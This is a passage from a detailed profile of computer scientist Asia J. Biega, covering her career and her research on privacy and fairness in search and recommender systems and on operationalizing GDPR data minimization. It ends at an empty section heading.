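# Asia J. Biega: career and research in responsible computing

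## Career, honours and public positions

Asia J. Biega is a computer scientist who heads the Responsible Computing research group at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP) in Bochum, Germany. She studies how search engines, recommender systems and social platforms affect the people who use them. In much of her work, she tries to turn principles of data protection law into something that a program can compute or a researcher can measure. She earned her doctorate in Saarbrücken, at Saarland University and two Max Planck institutes, and then held a postdoctoral post at Microsoft Research in Montréal. She signed her earliest papers and her thesis as Joanna Biega; since 2017 she has published papers as Asia J. Biega.

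Her main field is information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search engines and other systems for finding and ranking items. A search engine estimates how relevant each document in its collection is to a query and lists the most relevant first. If it also stores a person's past queries, it can personalize the list. For example, someone who often looks up programming questions and searches for "python" probably means the language, not the snake. A recommender system works similarly but without a query, predicting which items a person will like from recorded behaviour, such as past ratings.

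The introduction to Biega's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Privacy and Fairness in Search Systems* (2018), distinguishes two groups of people whom such systems can harm. Searchers, who type the queries, can lose privacy because the company keeps those queries. Search subjects are the people whom the system ranks, such as job seekers on LinkedIn, hosts on Airbnb, musicians on Spotify and anybody who posts on Twitter. They can lose income if they rank too low, or lose privacy if their posts turn up when a stranger searches for a disease.

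The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on the use of personal data, requires an organisation to have a legal basis before it processes such data. One basis is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which lets an organisation process data without consent if the person's rights do not override its own interest. Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect data for specified purposes and must not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Under the principle of data minimization, it must limit the data to what is necessary for those purposes. The law gives no formula for "necessary", so a company that runs a recommender system has to decide how many ratings are enough. Operationalizing a principle means defining it precisely enough to compute, measure or test.

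### From a knowledge base to a thesis on privacy

Biega's first publications concerned YAGO, a large store of machine-readable facts about people, places and things, known as a knowledge base. Its builders extract the facts automatically from Wikipedia and combine them with WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and GeoNames, a database of places. Biega's homepage lists five papers from 2013 to 2016 with Fabian Suchanek, a computer scientist and one of YAGO's creators. The first, a demonstration at the 2013 World Wide Web Conference, presented the software architecture behind the version named YAGO2s. A second paper from that year extracted historical information from the French newspaper *Le Monde*. Work published in 2015 introduced YAGO3, which drew on Wikipedias in several languages, and a system for collecting entities from the web by their unique identifiers.

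In her thesis acknowledgements, Biega thanks Suchanek for introducing her to research and for later talking her into a doctorate. She also thanks her mother, who in a small Polish town in the 1980s and 1990s wanted her daughters to become engineers.

Biega turned to privacy in 2014, in a workshop paper with Ida Mele and Gerhard Weikum. They used the words in a person's search history to estimate whether that person was in a sensitive state, such as depression or pregnancy. Like the earlier YAGO project, this work inferred structured facts from large amounts of text, but the facts were about private individuals who had not agreed to their collection.

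Weikum, a database and information retrieval researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, became her doctoral adviser. Krishna Gummadi, who studies social computing systems at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), was co-adviser. Biographies of Biega differ slightly on where she took the degree, naming either the two institutes or the Saarbrücken Graduate School of Computer Science. She did the research at the institutes, and Saarland University awarded the title, Doctor of Engineering. The thesis is dated December 2018, and she defended it on 1 April 2019. Carlos Castillo and Wolfgang Nejdl reviewed it alongside her two advisers. *Joanna Asia Biega*, in MPI-SWS's record of where its former students went, lists her next position as tenure-track faculty at MPI-SP and omits her years in Montréal.

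The thesis combines four papers published from 2016 to 2018 at SIGIR or CIKM, two of the main conferences in information retrieval. Three are on privacy and one is on the fair ranking of people. Biega was first author of all four, but in the thesis she does not count an efficient algorithm in one paper or the experiments with recommender systems in another among its contributions.

While in Saarbrücken, Biega coordinated the university's course on information retrieval and data mining in the winter of 2017–18. She also advised a master's thesis by Sedigheh Eslami and a bachelor's thesis by Jana Schmidt, each of which led to a joint paper. At some point before the end of 2018, she was an intern with Google's Privacy Infrastructure Team in Zurich, according to the acknowledgements. Later biographies refer to this as industrial experience at Google, and her homepage mentions work on privacy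 infrastructure.

### Montréal

Biega went from Saarbrücken to Microsoft Research Montréal, where she was a postdoctoral researcher in the Fairness, Accountability, Transparency and Ethics in AI (FATE) group. She had given a talk at the Montréal laboratory in August 2018. Neither her homepage nor her institute profile gives dates for the post, but she had left it by early 2021. She also advised Microsoft's product teams on privacy and FATE-related questions.

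During this period, Biega co-wrote the proposal for a track on fair ranking at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). TREC is an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which research groups test their search systems on the same documents and score them with the same metrics. The track first ran in 2019 and again in 2020, and Biega organised the first round with Fernando Diaz, Michael Ekstrand and Sebastian Kohlmeier. Before then, researchers studying fairness in rankings mostly chose their own data and measures, which made their results hard to compare.

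Diaz, an information retrieval researcher who specialises in evaluation, became her most frequent co-author in these years. Her other important new collaborator was the legal scholar Michèle Finck. In 2020 she and Finck, with three computer scientists, published a first attempt to define data minimization in computational terms. Finck and Biega then wrote a longer legal and technical analysis of data minimization and purpose limitation. Biega also kept her ties to Saarbrücken, publishing papers with Gummadi, Abhijnan Chakraborty and others on inequality between recipients on donation websites and on fairness in ride-hailing.

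Biega mentored younger researchers. Tom Sühr of TU Berlin interned with her in 2018–19, and in 2020 she worked with Divya Shanmugam of MIT, Maria Antoniak of Cornell, and Ruohan Li and Jianxiang Li, both of Carnegie Mellon.

### The Responsible Computing group

By early 2021 Biega had moved to MPI-SP in Bochum, then the newest of the Max Planck Society's computer science institutes. She was already leading the Responsible Computing group and hiring for it, according to a version of her homepage that lists talks in March and April 2021 as upcoming. The month the group began is not on that page or in her institute profile, *Asia J. Biega*.

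Both pages give her rank as "tenure-track faculty member (W2)". W2 is the middle of three German pay grades for professors, between W1 for junior professors and W3 for holders of full chairs. The term "tenure-track" needs explaining because a Max Planck institute is a research organisation, not a university. Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *2026 Tenure-Track Faculty Openings at the CS Max Planck Institutes*, describes the terms on which three of the computer science institutes, including MPI-SP, now hire. Faculty choose their own research agenda and lead a team of doctoral students and postdocs. They may teach university courses, and the institute funds them continuously on top of any outside grants they win. The first appointment lasts six years. In the sixth year the institute evaluates the researcher and can offer a permanent contract if the evaluation goes well.

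If Biega's contract follows that pattern, an appointment that began by early 2021 had entered its sixth year by spring 2026, unless her tenure clock was paused. Her rank may therefore be about to change or have changed already. The best evidence of her current position is CASA's *Women in IT Security*, which in September 2026 still listed her as tenure-track faculty at MPI-SP and head of the group. CASA is a large publicly funded research cluster on computer security at Ruhr University Bochum, and Biega is one of its principal investigators. The profile is undated, so it is better evidence of where she works than of her exact rank.

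Biega says the group studies online socio-technical systems, by which she means "the algorithms, the people, the legal regulations, the interfaces and the data" taken together. These systems influence users' behaviour, thinking and well-being, and are in turn shaped by users' biases and preferences. For example, a ranking algorithm that learns from clicks will pick up whatever prejudice guided them. The systems include search, recommendation, social media, crowdsourcing, the sharing economy and assistive typing, which covers tools that suggest the next word.

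Biega's small group initially planned three lines of work: operationalizing concepts from data protection law, especially data minimization; modelling human biases in search and social systems; and developing ways to measure the harm these systems do to behaviour, beliefs and well-being. The legal work has brought Biega the most recognition so far, and it also depends most on people from outside computer science. She writes that her group's collaborations should let it lend computing expertise to research in other fields as well as produce technical papers.

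Her colleagues at the institute have included Lin Kyi, a doctoral student whose research spans data protection law and the study of how people use computers, and Sushil Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, a research assistant. Both worked with Biega on a study of how websites invoke legitimate interest. The study's other three authors came from a law school in Utrecht, a computer science department in Washington and a chair of public law and computer science in Karlsruhe.

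### Honours and conference roles

That study won the article category of the Stefano Rodotà Data Protection Award in 2024. The award comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The jury is the bureau of the committee for Convention 108, the Council's data protection treaty. Short biographies of Biega tend to report, correctly, that her work received the award, but they omit that the Council named Kyi as the winner, for "her co-authored article". Its announcement listed Biega as the last of five co-authors, a position that in computer science often goes to the senior researcher on a project.

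Biega individually received the GI-DBIS Dissertation Award from the databases and information systems section of the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik). According to TU Darmstadt's *Tiemo Bang has received the DBIS Dissertation Award 2023 for his thesis* (2023), the section has since 2001 given up to three such prizes at its BTW conference, to people who passed their doctoral examination with distinction in the two preceding years. This rule implies that Biega passed with distinction. The biographies that mention her prize leave out the year, but it was most likely 2021, because she defended in April 2019 and dblp's *Datenbanksysteme für Business, Technologie und Web (BTW 2021)* places the 2021 conference in Dresden in September of that year.

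*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* was nominated for the best-paper award at CIKM 2020. Diaz was its first author and Biega the fourth of five. The paper is about how to evaluate a system that varies its rankings from one search to the next, a problem close to the fairness chapter of Biega's thesis.

Biega's most prominent role in the research community is at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, called FAT* until 2020. The 2025 edition took place in Athens from 23 to 26 June. Shortly before it opened, the organisers expected more than 500 people and had 217 peer-reviewed papers on the programme, as well as workshops and tutorials. Max Planck Law's *Data Protection in Data-Driven Systems*, which announces a talk she gave to a network of the society's legal researchers, lists Biega as General Co-Chair. An earlier speaker biography from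 CPDP, a European conference on computers, privacy and data protection, calls her the incoming General Chair. The conference's own press release, ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens to Shape the Future* (2025), quotes one General Co-Chair, Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, and does not mention her. These sources don't conflict, since co-chairs share the role, but the evidence for hers comes from biographies written for other events.

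According to those biographies, she has also served as an external expert for the European Commission and received a Notable Reviewer Award from SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. She has reviewed for most of the large conferences in her area, including SIGIR, KDD and AAAI.

### Public positions

Biega's statements outside research papers are mostly about how much personal data companies collect and why the law has not restricted them more. She states her view most fully in the abstract of the Max Planck Law talk, where she argues that contemporary AI systems rely on extensive collection of personal data even as the harm to society grows. She writes that rules to prevent harm already exist, naming purpose limitation, data minimization and the need for a valid basis such as consent or legitimate interest, but that practice leaves "much to be desired". She attributes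 this to both computational and human factors and thinks that research can help with both.

Biega's account of weak data protection is compatible with blaming bad laws or corporate bad faith, and with calling for new laws or heavier fines in response. But it also gives computer scientists work to do in the meantime. If engineers do not know how to tell when a system has enough data, even a tougher regulator will have trouble proving that it has too much.

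Biega has also spoken to a broader audience in *Data Minimization, Privacy, and Responsible Computing*, an episode of the Offspring Podcast from the Max Planck Society's network of doctoral researchers. She explains what the GDPR is, how companies gather data, and why they gather far more than they need. She also discusses how people can avoid sharing data unknowingly, and compares her time with teams at Google and Microsoft to academic life.

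Biega has appealed to business readers' self-interest. In *Interview Of The Week*, a feature of the business publication *The Innovator*, Schenker asked her how companies should approach AI ethics and digital trust. Biega answered that consumers still need educating but are growing more aware of privacy, security and ethics, and added, "It is in your company's interest to do a better job protecting them." This is slightly at odds with the talk. If protecting users were already profitable, lax practice would be hard to explain, at least among firms that understand their own business. The two claims are consistent only if the commercial reward is still to come and depends on consumers who can tell good protection from bad. That is hard for consumers to do, since the data collection she worries about often happens without their knowledge.

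Biega has also taken part in discussions about whether some systems should exist at all. At FAT* 2020 she helped to organise a plenary session titled "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy", which she later described as a panel on technology refusal. Most research on fairness in computing, including her own thesis, takes a system as given and tries to improve it. Organising a panel does not commit her to a particular answer, so the session does not show that she opposes new technology in general. Data minimization raises a similar question about whether a company should have collected each piece of data in the first place. Around the same time she joined an expert roundtable on the governance of facial recognition in Canada, a technology for which refusal is a realistic policy option, and in 2021 she co-authored an article in *Communications of the ACM* on responsible computing during the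 COVID-19 pandemic.

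## Privacy and fairness in search: algorithms tested on recorded data

Much of Biega's doctoral thesis is about exposure, which occurs whenever a search system shows a person to a stranger. Exposure can bring the people being ranked an income or compromise their privacy. One chapter is about distributing wanted exposure fairly, two are about warning people of unwanted exposure, and another is about protecting the people who search. Biega tested her methods on data that websites had already recorded or that she generated herself. When she needed human opinions, she mostly paid crowd workers for them.

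### Who stands out in a community

Older privacy models suit databases better than conversation. Differential privacy, for example, protects the people in a dataset by adding random noise to the statistics published about them. People who post in a health forum want others to read what they wrote, and noise would garble it. A warning about privacy risks might help them instead.

In *R-Susceptibility* (2016), Biega, Gummadi and colleagues imagined a drug company that wants to advertise to the million Facebook users, out of a billion, who seem most likely to be depressed. The company can rank all users by how depressed they sound and start at the top, without being certain about anybody. The researchers therefore defined a user's risk as their position in that ranking and called this measure Rank-Susceptibility.

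To compute it, a program needs a list of words associated with a topic such as depression. A topic model supplies this list, with a weight for each word, by finding words that tend to occur together in a large body of text. The program turns the list and each of the user's posts into vectors, and scores the user by the post whose vector is closest in direction to the list's. This basic score would put psychiatrists near the top. One refinement therefore subtracts the user's similarity to other topics in the same field, because doctors write about many illnesses while patients write mostly about one. Another averages the scores from the user's three highest-scoring weeks, which reduces the effect of a brief interest prompted by a news story.

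The researchers also had to decide which topics are sensitive. Seven crowd workers judged each of 1,200 topics by its main words, and all seven rated only 75 of the topics as sensitive. For the main test, the researchers chose depression, drug addiction, HIV, pregnancy and debt. They took 1,100 profiles from AOL's 2006 search log, two health forums and the question-and-answer site Quora. Human judges read each profile and said whether they suspected that the person or a relative was in the state being tested.

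The table gives the results as R-precision. For example, if the judges suspected 24 AOL users of being depressed, R-precision is the share of those 24 whom the program placed in its top 24. The entropy score is a baseline adapted from older privacy research. The figures for random order follow from the judges' counts.

| Data | Profiles | Suspected by a majority of judges | Random order | Entropy score | Best topic-based score |
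|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL searches | 500 | 99 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Health forums | 400 | 134 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Quora | 200 | 68 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

On Quora, both the entropy score and the basic topic score (at 0.36) did worse than a random ordering of the users. For pregnancy, the judges suspected 21 of 40 Quora users, but only two of them were in the program's top 21. Biega and colleagues explain that many people on Quora write about a topic because somebody else asked about it. Subtracting related topics raised the number from two to nine, still below the eleven expected by chance.

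The judges' suspicions are not diagnoses, but this matters less because the risk is looking depressed to an insurer or employer. The sampling is a bigger problem. For AOL and the health forums, the researchers picked many high-scoring users because a random sample would have contained almost nobody in the relevant states. Such people are rarer in a whole community, so the top of the ranking there would contain more false alarms.

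### Which searches lead to a person

A user who learns that they rank high for depression still doesn't know which post is responsible or who might come across it. To find out, Biega, Ghazimatin and colleagues reversed the usual search process in *Learning to Un-Rank* (2017). They started from a post and found every query that would return it among the top results. As an example of why this matters, Biega writes in her thesis that attackers reportedly scraped around 2 billion Facebook profiles in 2018 by typing e-mail addresses and phone numbers into the site's own search engine.

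The team used 51,550 Twitter profiles, with about 5.5 million tweets from 2009, and some 45 million queries of one or two words. More than 35,000 users could be found through over 100 queries each, while 3,196 could not be found through any. How widely a person was exposed was a poor guide to how much they would mind. The most exposed user, found by almost 4 million queries, had posted only the titles of songs playing on the radio, while no query could find a user who had tweeted "i hate animals".

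The list of 4 million queries was too long for anyone to read, so the team trained a program to put the most worrying ones first. It learned from whether the author had later deleted the matching tweet and whether the words in the query were more common on Whisper, an app for anonymous posts, than on Twitter. Crowd workers then judged 5,000 queries from 100 users, with three workers per query saying whether they would feel concerned if their own tweet came up. At least one worker was concerned about 46% of the queries overall and 64% of those in the program's top five. A much simpler method, ranking queries by how few tweets they matched, scored 55% for its top five. Over the top twenty, the two methods were nearly level, at 51% for the program and 49% for the simpler method.

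The program gave the most weight to words about sex, which Biega and colleagues attribute to Whisper, where most posts concern sexuality. Its lists of supposedly sensitive queries include "gay norway" and "lesbian music". A warning system built this way would treat any mention of gay people as a privacy problem. The workers' judgments also changed when a second survey showed them the tweet along with the query. Some queries that had seemed harmless now worried them, and vice versa.

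### Hiding in shared accounts

The risk to searchers comes from the search engine's own record of their queries. *Privacy through Solidarity* (Biega, Saha Roy and Weikum, 2017) starts from the observation that a search engine often needs only part of that record to personalize a result. For example, it can personalize results for "python" using the searcher's other programming queries, without their medical ones. Biega's later work on data minimization takes up the same idea.

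They proposed placing a server with a pool of shared accounts between users and the search engine. When a user searches, the server picks one of these accounts, sends the query from it, passes back the results and then deletes the link between the user and the query. To the search engine, each account looks like one person, but it contains pieces of many people's histories. Picking accounts at random hides users best, but it scatters the related queries that personalization depends on. The server can instead pick the account whose contents best fit the query. A setting called α fixes how often the server chooses at random, from never (0) to always (1).

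No public search logs with user profiles were available, so the researchers built a query log by extracting keywords from questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The log contained 253,000 queries from 975 users. They measured privacy by comparing each user's mix of topics with that of the most similar shared account, where a larger difference means better privacy. They measured the loss of usefulness by how far the order of the top 100 results differed from the order the user's own account would have produced. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased the privacy score from 0.32 to 0.86 and the loss only from 0.17 to 0.27. Random accounts did fairly well because each one resembled an average member of the community.

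Recommendations changed more. For 1,719 people who had rated music on Amazon, the mean squared change in predicted ratings was 0.50 with α at 0 and 0.69 with α at 1. Biega and colleagues call 0.50 very low, but on a scale from one to five stars it means a typical change of about 0.7 of a star. Both tests measure how far results move from the original personalized ones, so they don't show whether the changed results are worse.

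The method works best for people with varied interests, whose histories split into self-contained pieces. Someone who searches for only one thing cannot hide it without giving up personalization. Users also have to trust whoever runs the server. The researchers suggest publishing its code and letting a non-profit such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation operate it. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Mediator Accounts* lists two follow-up papers, one that uses the method to protect the data of people who have left a forum and another that improves the conversion of questions into queries.

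### Sharing out attention

The fairness chapter is about people who want to be seen in search results. Searchers look mostly at the first few results, even when an experimenter has shuffled them, a habit known as position bias. Attention therefore falls steeply down the ranking, whether or not relevance does. If two flats are equally relevant, any single ranking still has to put one first, and that one gets more attention than it deserves.

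Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, proposed judging a series of rankings instead. They divide each item's total attention over the series by its total relevance. The series is fair if the result is the same for every item:

(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ) / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) = the same value for all items

Here a is the share of attention that the item receives in each of m rankings, and r is its share of relevance. The researchers call this condition equity of amortized attention. To measure how far a series departs from it, they take the gap between each item's total attention A and total relevance R, ignore the sign, and add up the gaps:

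unfairness = |A₁ − R₁| + |A₂ − R₂| + … + |Aₙ − Rₙ|

Suppose two listings each have relevance 0.5, and that first place gets 0.7 of the attention and second place 0.3. After one search, the first listing is 0.2 over its share and the second is 0.2 under, for a total unfairness of 0.4. If the site swaps them for the next search, each listing's attention and relevance both total 1.0, and unfairness falls to zero. If the site never swaps them, unfairness grows by 0.4 with every search.

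Swapping the listings doesn't make the results worse here because both are equally relevant. If their relevance were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the better listing should come first in three searches out of four. Its total attention would then be 3 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.4, which equals 4 × 0.6. But in the fourth search, the visitor would see the worse listing on top.

To limit this loss of quality, the researchers set a minimum quality for each ranking. Their measure adds up the relevance of the top results, giving lower positions less weight, and divides the sum by that of the original ranking. If only first place counts, the swapped ranking in the second example has a quality of 0.62. With a minimum of 0.8, a site would never make the swap, and unfairness would grow by 0.2 per search. The minimum can range from 0, which allows any order, to 1, which allows only reordering among ties.

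For each new search, the algorithm looks for the order that minimizes total unfairness without breaking the quality limit. This is an integer linear program, an optimization problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Each pairing of an item with a position is an unknown that can be 0 or 1, so Boston's 3,944 Airbnb listings would require over 15 million unknowns per search. The researchers therefore let the algorithm reorder only 100 candidates at a time, combining the most relevant items with those furthest behind on attention.

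They tested the method on artificial rankings of 100 items, on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, and on about 20,000 Stack Exchange queries. For Airbnb, they used guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. They calculated attention with one of two formulas, which either gave all of it to first place or halved it with each position and gave none after the fifth.

When all 100 artificial items were equally relevant and first place took all the attention, unfairness returned to zero every 100 searches, after each item had been in first place once. When relevance fell off steeply, the method did not change the original order at any quality threshold of 0.5 or above. The Airbnb data was closer to the first case, because guests give most listings similar high ratings. In one test, the researchers cycled through seven rankings based on different ratings, such as cleanliness and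 location. So many listings tied at the top that the method did very well even with a threshold of 1, which allowed no loss of ranking quality for visitors.

In Boston, when all attention went to first place, unfairness returned to near zero only about every 3,944 searches, so a host might wait through thousands of searches for one appearance at the top. In some runs, unfairness rose steadily for long stretches because the 100 candidates included no one the program could promote without breaking the quality limit. On Stack Exchange, each author appeared in few rankings, so unfairness took longer to even out.

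The experiments used formulas to estimate attention and did not observe people searching for a flat. The formula in which attention halves at each position does resemble the findings of earlier studies of position bias. If a live site moved weaker listings to the top, visitors might scroll further down or trust the ranking less, and either would change the value of the top position. The simulation also used the same ratings throughout, whereas extra bookings on a real site bring new reviews. It included no data on hosts' income, which is the main reason they care about attention.

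The privacy tests also did not involve people using the methods. Crowd workers said how they would feel about a stranger's tweet, but nobody warned Twitter users and observed what they deleted. Nobody searched through a shared account either. With real users, people who felt better hidden might have searched for different things, and a search engine might have blocked the shared accounts.

### A common test for fair rankings

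Equity of amortized attention requires a running total for every item. Biega then worked with Fernando Diaz and three others on a version that needs only one query. In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020), the search engine draws a ranking at random each time someone types the query. Equally relevant items should receive equal exposure on average, and a system that always returns the same ranking violates this rule.

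The ideal lottery shuffles ties and otherwise keeps more relevant items above less relevant ones. The score is the squared distance between the exposure that items get, ε, and the exposure they would get from the ideal lottery, ε*:

‖ε − ε*‖² = ‖ε‖² − 2 ε·ε* + ‖ε*‖²

The first term measures how unequal the exposure is, the second measures how much of it goes to relevant items, and the third is fixed for a given query. For the two equal listings, a fixed order gives 0.58 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.08, and tossing a coin for first place gives zero. Separating inequality from relevance matters because shuffling all the results would also equalize exposure but would give much of it to irrelevant items.

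The two ideas of fairness produce different rankings when items differ in relevance. If two listings have relevance of 0.6 and 0.4, equity of attention puts the worse one first in a quarter of searches. The ideal lottery always puts the better one first, so that listing gets 0.7 of the attention for 0.6 of the relevance. Searchers get better results under the lottery, but slightly weaker items get less attention. The lottery also ensures equality only on average, so an item that loses the draw on a rare query may never get another chance.

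Biega and Diaz helped turn this work into a public test, the Fair Ranking track at TREC. According to *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020), teams ranked academic papers from Semantic Scholar, an open collection run by the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers scored each ranking for usefulness to readers and fairness to authors, and expected usefulness to drop as fairness improved.

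The track replaced the fixed attention formulas with a model of a reader who works down the list and may stop after any paper. Suppose half of all readers find what they need in the first paper, and nine in ten of the rest carry on. The author of the second paper then gets an exposure of 0.45, against 1 for the first. An author's exposure therefore depends on how useful the papers above theirs are to readers. In the second year, teams submitted several rankings for each query, and the organisers used stored data and a simulated reader to score them by expected exposure (*Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track*, 2021).

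Other research has built on both measures. *Privacy-Preserving Fair Item Ranking* (2023) defines fairness as equity of amortized attention. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) extends expected exposure from a single query to every pairing of user and item in a recommender system.

### Doubts about relevance and queries

All of these measures depend on relevance scores. In 2018, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum assumed that a system's scores were proportional to true relevance and used them as a stand-in for how much attention an item deserves. Biega had reason to doubt this assumption even then, since her thesis discusses how relevance learned from clicks can be biased.

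*The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023), which she co-authored, examines that assumption. Researchers usually allocate exposure in proportion to "worthiness", but they leave the word undefined and use relevance instead. This choice implies a moral view of who deserves what, and it can hide the unfairness that the measure should detect. Suppose the listings with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 are in fact equally good, and guests marked one down because of the host's name. If a site puts the favoured listing first in three searches out of four, its unfairness score is zero, even though the other host keeps losing attention.

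The 2018 paper offers a partial solution. If a site suspects that its scores are biased and cannot correct them, it can give every item equal attention regardless of relevance. But the site has to know that its scores are biased, and it can no longer favour listings that really are better.

Adding up attention across searches causes another problem, because some searches are unpleasant to appear in. Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, including Biega, call this the polarity of a query in *What's in a Query* (2025). Earlier methods treat all queries as interchangeable. Suppose one of the two equal listings comes first when people search for the best hosts in town, and the other comes first when they search for the worst. Each listing gets 0.7 of the attention in one search and 0.3 in the other, so unfairness is zero by the 2018 measure, yet one host has had nearly all the benefit.

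Balagopalan and colleagues propose DistFaiR, a method that accounts for a query's polarity and for both the total attention each person receives and how that attention is distributed. In her thesis, Biega treated wanted and unwanted exposure in separate chapters, with Airbnb hosts in one and Twitter users in another. The 2025 paper allows for the same person receiving both kinds of exposure on the same site.

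## Data minimization: legal analysis and computational experiments

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles of data minimization and purpose limitation. Personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes" of the processing, and those purposes must be "specified, explicit and legitimate". Determining how much data is necessary therefore requires knowing its purpose first.

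The purpose of collecting data is hard to define for a service that personalizes. A film site could recommend the most popular films to everybody without storing any ratings. It collects ratings to improve its recommendations, and almost any extra rating might improve them slightly, so there is no obvious point at which it has enough. The Article 29 Working Party, formerly the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, considered "improving user experience" too vague to count as a purpose.

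### Necessary for what quality?

Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, proposed tying the purpose to a performance metric. A site decides how good its recommendations must be, and then keeps only as much data as it needs to reach that quality. The researchers, who included Finck, wrote two versions of this rule. In both, the site keeps the same number of ratings, k, for every user and looks for the smallest k that passes a test. Q(all) is the quality of a user's recommendations with all their ratings, Q(k) is the quality with k ratings, and λ is the loss that the site accepts:

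global: average Q(all) − average Q(k) ≤ λ

per-user: Q(all) − Q(k) ≤ λ for every user

Suppose ten users each have a prediction error of 0.9 when the site uses all their ratings, and the site accepts an increase of 0.1, which makes the target 1.0. After minimization, nine users still have an error of 0.9 and the tenth has an error of 1.9. The average is 1.0, so the site meets the global definition, but it fails the per-user definition because the tenth user's error is above the target. To meet the per-user definition, the site would have to keep more ratings from all ten users.

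The team tested both definitions on about 2,500 users of the film site MovieLens, each with at least 45 ratings, and checked the results on a similar number of people who had rated places on Google. They gave the recommender all the ratings of 70% of the users. For each of the others, they set aside some ratings for testing and gave the recommender only 1, 3, 7, 15 or up to 100 of the rest. They selected these ratings in seven ways: at random, the most recent, the user's favourites, the user's least favourites, the films that most people had rated, the films with the most varied ratings, and the films with the most typical audience.

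They also compared two standard recommenders. Nearest neighbours predicts a rating from the ratings of the 30 most similar users. Matrix factorization describes each user and each film with 30 numbers learned from the data, and predicts a high rating when the two sets match. The table gives the average error on MovieLens, in stars on a scale from 0.5 to 5.

| Recommender and selection | 1 rating | 3 | 7 | 15 | All |
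|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, random | 1.062 | 1.051 | 1.013 | 0.963 | 0.915 |
| Nearest neighbours, most-rated films | 1.064 | 1.007 | 0.966 | 0.935 | 0.915 |
| Matrix factorization, random | 0.876 | 0.861 | 0.843 | 0.828 | 0.818 |
| Matrix factorization, favourites | 0.886 | 0.913 | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.818 |

When matrix factorization used only seven random ratings from a user, leaving out 90% of their data, its error rose by only 0.025. When it used ratings of the user's favourite films instead, its predictions got worse as the number of ratings grew from 1 to 15, probably because those ratings showed only what the user liked. The nearest-neighbours method did better with widely rated films, which quickly matched a user with people who had similar tastes.

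Matrix factorization did well with minimized data partly because it also relied on other people's ratings, which the researchers had not minimized. On a separate measure of how well it ordered its top ten films, it scored 0.793 whether it had one of a person's ratings, chosen at random, or all of them. Its predictions include each film's general popularity, which it learns from other people. When the researchers removed this and similar averages, minimization reduced recommendation quality more.

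The results were much worse for individuals. The overall spread of errors hardly changed, but different people had the large ones. Biega and colleagues used six characteristics, such as how many films a person had rated and how popular those films were, to try to predict who would be worse off. For the nearest-neighbour method, these explained at most about 10% of the variation. A site therefore could not easily identify the vulnerable users in advance and keep more data for them.

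Biega and colleagues also report that people with a low error on full data tended to lose the most, and they conclude that minimization hurts underserved users. But a low error means good service, so this pattern suggests that minimization hurts well-served users more. Their separate concern about minorities is more plausible, because a few ratings may be enough to identify common tastes, while someone with rare tastes has to reveal more to get equally good recommendations.

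### Are the principles obsolete?

These experiments were also relevant to a legal dispute. Critics had argued for years that data minimization and purpose limitation were unworkable with big data. Companies often discover uses for data after collecting it, so requiring them to specify a purpose in advance may prevent useful discoveries. Limiting how much they collect may also leave too little data for machine learning. The legal scholars Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins concluded in 2016 that purpose limitation would have to be abandoned.

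Biega and Finck (2021) argue in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* that data-driven systems could use much less data than they do. In personalized search, translation and image recognition, each additional batch of data tends to improve results less than the one before. Since 2020, Google has by default deleted new users' web activity after a fixed period, which suggests that at least one large company can manage without the oldest data. Removing irrelevant data can also make a model more accurate.

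This evidence counters the claim that minimization is technically impossible. It is weaker against the claim that minimization is costly, because a company with hundreds of millions of users may profit from a very small improvement. Biega and Finck answer that objection by pointing to the harms the law exists to limit, including security breaches, wrong inferences about people and manipulation.

They concede that the duty to specify a purpose is largely an exercise in legal drafting. A video service that gives its purpose as improving user experience has not stated a valid one, but a service that writes "provide personalized video recommendations" very likely has, even if it collects exactly the same data. The ban on incompatible use is more restrictive. For example, a shop that collects an address for billing cannot then use it to recommend products by location.

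Data minimization has three parts. Relevance excludes data with no bearing on the purpose, such as a shopper's date of birth, unless the shop bases its recommendations on astrology. Necessity limits the amount of data. But adequacy can require more data, for instance when a model works badly for a group that is rare in the training set. The GDPR does not rank minimization above fairness or accuracy, so a company has to satisfy all of them.

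A performance test also gives companies an incentive to inflate their data needs. A firm can choose an algorithm that requires more data and then claim to need it. It could also request a large set of ratings in which every item seems to matter, even though a different, smaller set would work just as well. Data protection authorities often lack the staff and technical means to detect this. Removing one person's data from a trained model also often means retraining it from scratch, which is expensive.

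Even the purpose can differ from one user to another. Some people rate films to get recommendations, while others do it to keep a diary of what they have watched. A site that deleted the second group's ratings as unnecessary would erase their diaries. Biega and Finck suggest storing such data separately and not using it for personalization, but a site would first have to know why each person rated films.

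### Knowing when to stop

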